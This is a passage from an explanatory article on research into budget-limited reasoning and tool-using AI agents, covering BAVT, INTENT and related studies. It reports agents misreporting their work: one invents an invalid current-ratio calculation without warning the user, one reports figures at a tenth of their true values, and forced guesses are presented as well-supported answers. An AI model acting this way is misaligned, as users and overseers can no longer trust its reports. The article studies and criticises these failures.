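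An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, found the opposite, but it counted any mention of the hint as an admission. The newer measure is better because a model can mention the hint without admitting to using it, for example by writing "the professor thinks it's A, but I should decide for myself" and then picking A. Feron and the co-author also found no increase in answers that left out information when they tested the model on real chats. Neither test covers an agent that skips part of a long job.

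Too much pressure to shorten reasoning can remove it altogether. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that recommends search queries, describes how a fixed penalty on length eventually eliminated the reasoning before the model had learned to do without it. The model could then give a short answer by guessing a popular query without using the information about the user. Rewarding an exact length instead can lead a model to repeat itself to reach that length.

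### A search that narrows as the budget shrinks

Developers can put the planning into the software that runs a model instead of training the model. *Spend Less, Reason Better* describes a search procedure called the Budget-Aware Value Tree (BAVT), which answers questions by searching Wikipedia under hard caps on searches and written tokens. It keeps several lines of inquiry open. After each step, the same model scores that line's progress from 1 to 10. If the score reaches 8, the model answers. Otherwise, it continues if the score rose and tries a different approach if it didn't.

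BAVT uses the remaining budget to choose which line to extend next. Under the rule described earlier, it raises each value to the power 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of searches or tokens remaining, whichever is smaller. With five of ten searches and 1,000 of 4,000 tokens left, *r* is a quarter, so BAVT favors the highest-valued lines more strongly than it did at the start. If BAVT has no answer when the searches run out or only 20% of the tokens remain, the software makes the model answer from the most promising line.

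The researchers compared BAVT with an agent that repeated its attempts until it had used up the same budget, then took the most common answer. On four question sets, with caps of five searches and 2,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 33.8% correct with BAVT and 19.4% with repeated attempts, which needed four times the budget to reach 33.4%. Qwen3-30B, capped at five searches and 1,000 tokens, averaged 38.6% with BAVT and 28.9% with repeated attempts.

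Part of BAVT's gain may come from forcing a guess from unfinished work. The comparison counted only completed attempts, so those that ran out of budget contributed nothing.

A further test better isolates the effect of the budget rule. With a cap of ten searches, GPT-OSS-20B scored 21.5% when BAVT chose lines at random, 30.9% when it used the progress scores, and 38.8% when it also considered the remaining budget. Considering the budget thus added about 8 points with the same model and caps. The tests of BATS, the earlier system that decides whether to continue a search, did not include this comparison. However, most of this change of strategy happens in the software, and the model gets only a hint about the budget when it writes its first plan.

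### A planner for priced tools

BAVT counts every search as one call, but real tools have different prices. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces INTENT, a planner for agents with a hard money budget. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, INTENT simulates the rest of the task to find out which calls the agent currently plans to make. In the simulation, a small model trained on records of past tool use generates a successful result for each call, and the agent continues until it would give its answer.

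INTENT then allows for failures. If a call has a probability *p* of giving the agent what it wants, and the agent retries until it succeeds, it will need 1/*p* attempts on average. INTENT approves the proposed call if the agent can afford it and

0.5 × sum of (price ÷ *p*) ≤ remaining budget

The factor of 0.5 makes the rule less cautious. In one example, an agent with 50 credits planned to get Google's cash flow from a tool that charged 38 credits and had an estimated 35% chance of success, and then an income statement for 11 credits with a 97% chance. Dividing each price by its chance of success gives a total of about 120 credits. Half of that is still more than 50, so INTENT blocked the first call and showed the agent its estimates. If an agent immediately proposes a blocked call again, INTENT allows it if the remaining budget covers it, on the assumption that the call is necessary.

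Liu, Tian and colleagues tested INTENT on 765 tasks with a budget of 50 credits and tools priced at random between 5 and 50. The table shows the share of tasks completed within budget:

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Agent told prices and spending, budget not enforced | 30.9% | 48.5% |
| Fixed quota for each tool, budget enforced | 46.4% | 57.7% |
| BATS, budget enforced | 53.0% | 52.8% |
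| INTENT | 63.8% | 76.0% |

Agents that knew only their prices and spending went over budget in 32.8% of tasks with GPT-4.1 mini and 12.4% with GPT-5 nano, and each of those tasks counted as a failure. Overspending could explain nearly all of the difference for GPT-4.1 mini. It can explain only part of it for GPT-5 nano, because that agent would have succeeded on only 60.9% of tasks even if every overspent run had otherwise succeeded.

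Looking ahead also contributed less than the table might suggest. A version of INTENT that checked only the next call, with the same allowance for failure, still completed 60.2% of tasks with GPT-4.1 mini. INTENT had the same budget for tools as the agent that was only told its prices and spending, but it used about three times as many tokens.

### Better scores and unwanted responses

INTENT prevents the agent from ignoring the cap, because the software blocks any call that would exceed the budget. BAVT makes stopping early less likely, since it usually keeps searching until the budget is gone. The evidence on risky shortcuts and unreported omissions is much weaker, because neither study measured them.

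In the Google example, the user asked for cash flow, a balance sheet, an income statement and financial ratios, including the current ratio (current assets divided by current liabilities, the debts due within a year). The agent without INTENT spent 61 credits and failed the task. It told the user that it had exceeded the budget and hadn't obtained the current ratio, but it also reported several figures at about a tenth of the values the tools had returned.

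With INTENT, the agent spent 43 credits, and the researchers describe the run as successful. But it stayed within its budget by making up a calculation instead of fetching the ratios. It estimated current liabilities by subtracting shareholders' equity from total liabilities, which is not a valid method, and arrived at a current ratio of 0.73. It showed the calculation and told the user that current liabilities exceeded current assets, without warning that the result was unreliable.

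BAVT makes this kind of gap harder to see. Its instructions require a one-line final answer with no extra text, even when the software has forced the model to answer from incomplete evidence. A guess then looks the same as a well-supported answer, and the benchmark gives either one full credit if it is correct.

The training reward in *L1* likewise gives no credit for a wrong answer, whether or not the model admits that it skipped a check. Training against one unwanted response can lead to another. When Igbinedion and colleagues trained a model to give less weight to length, it mostly replaced giving up on the longer puzzles with long failed attempts.

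Developers could address this by scoring disclosure directly. In the Google example, a grader could give partial credit for three statements with a note that the ratio was missing, and less credit if the ratio was invented. In BAVT, the software itself forces the answer, so it could label that answer as forced without using any of the model's tokens.
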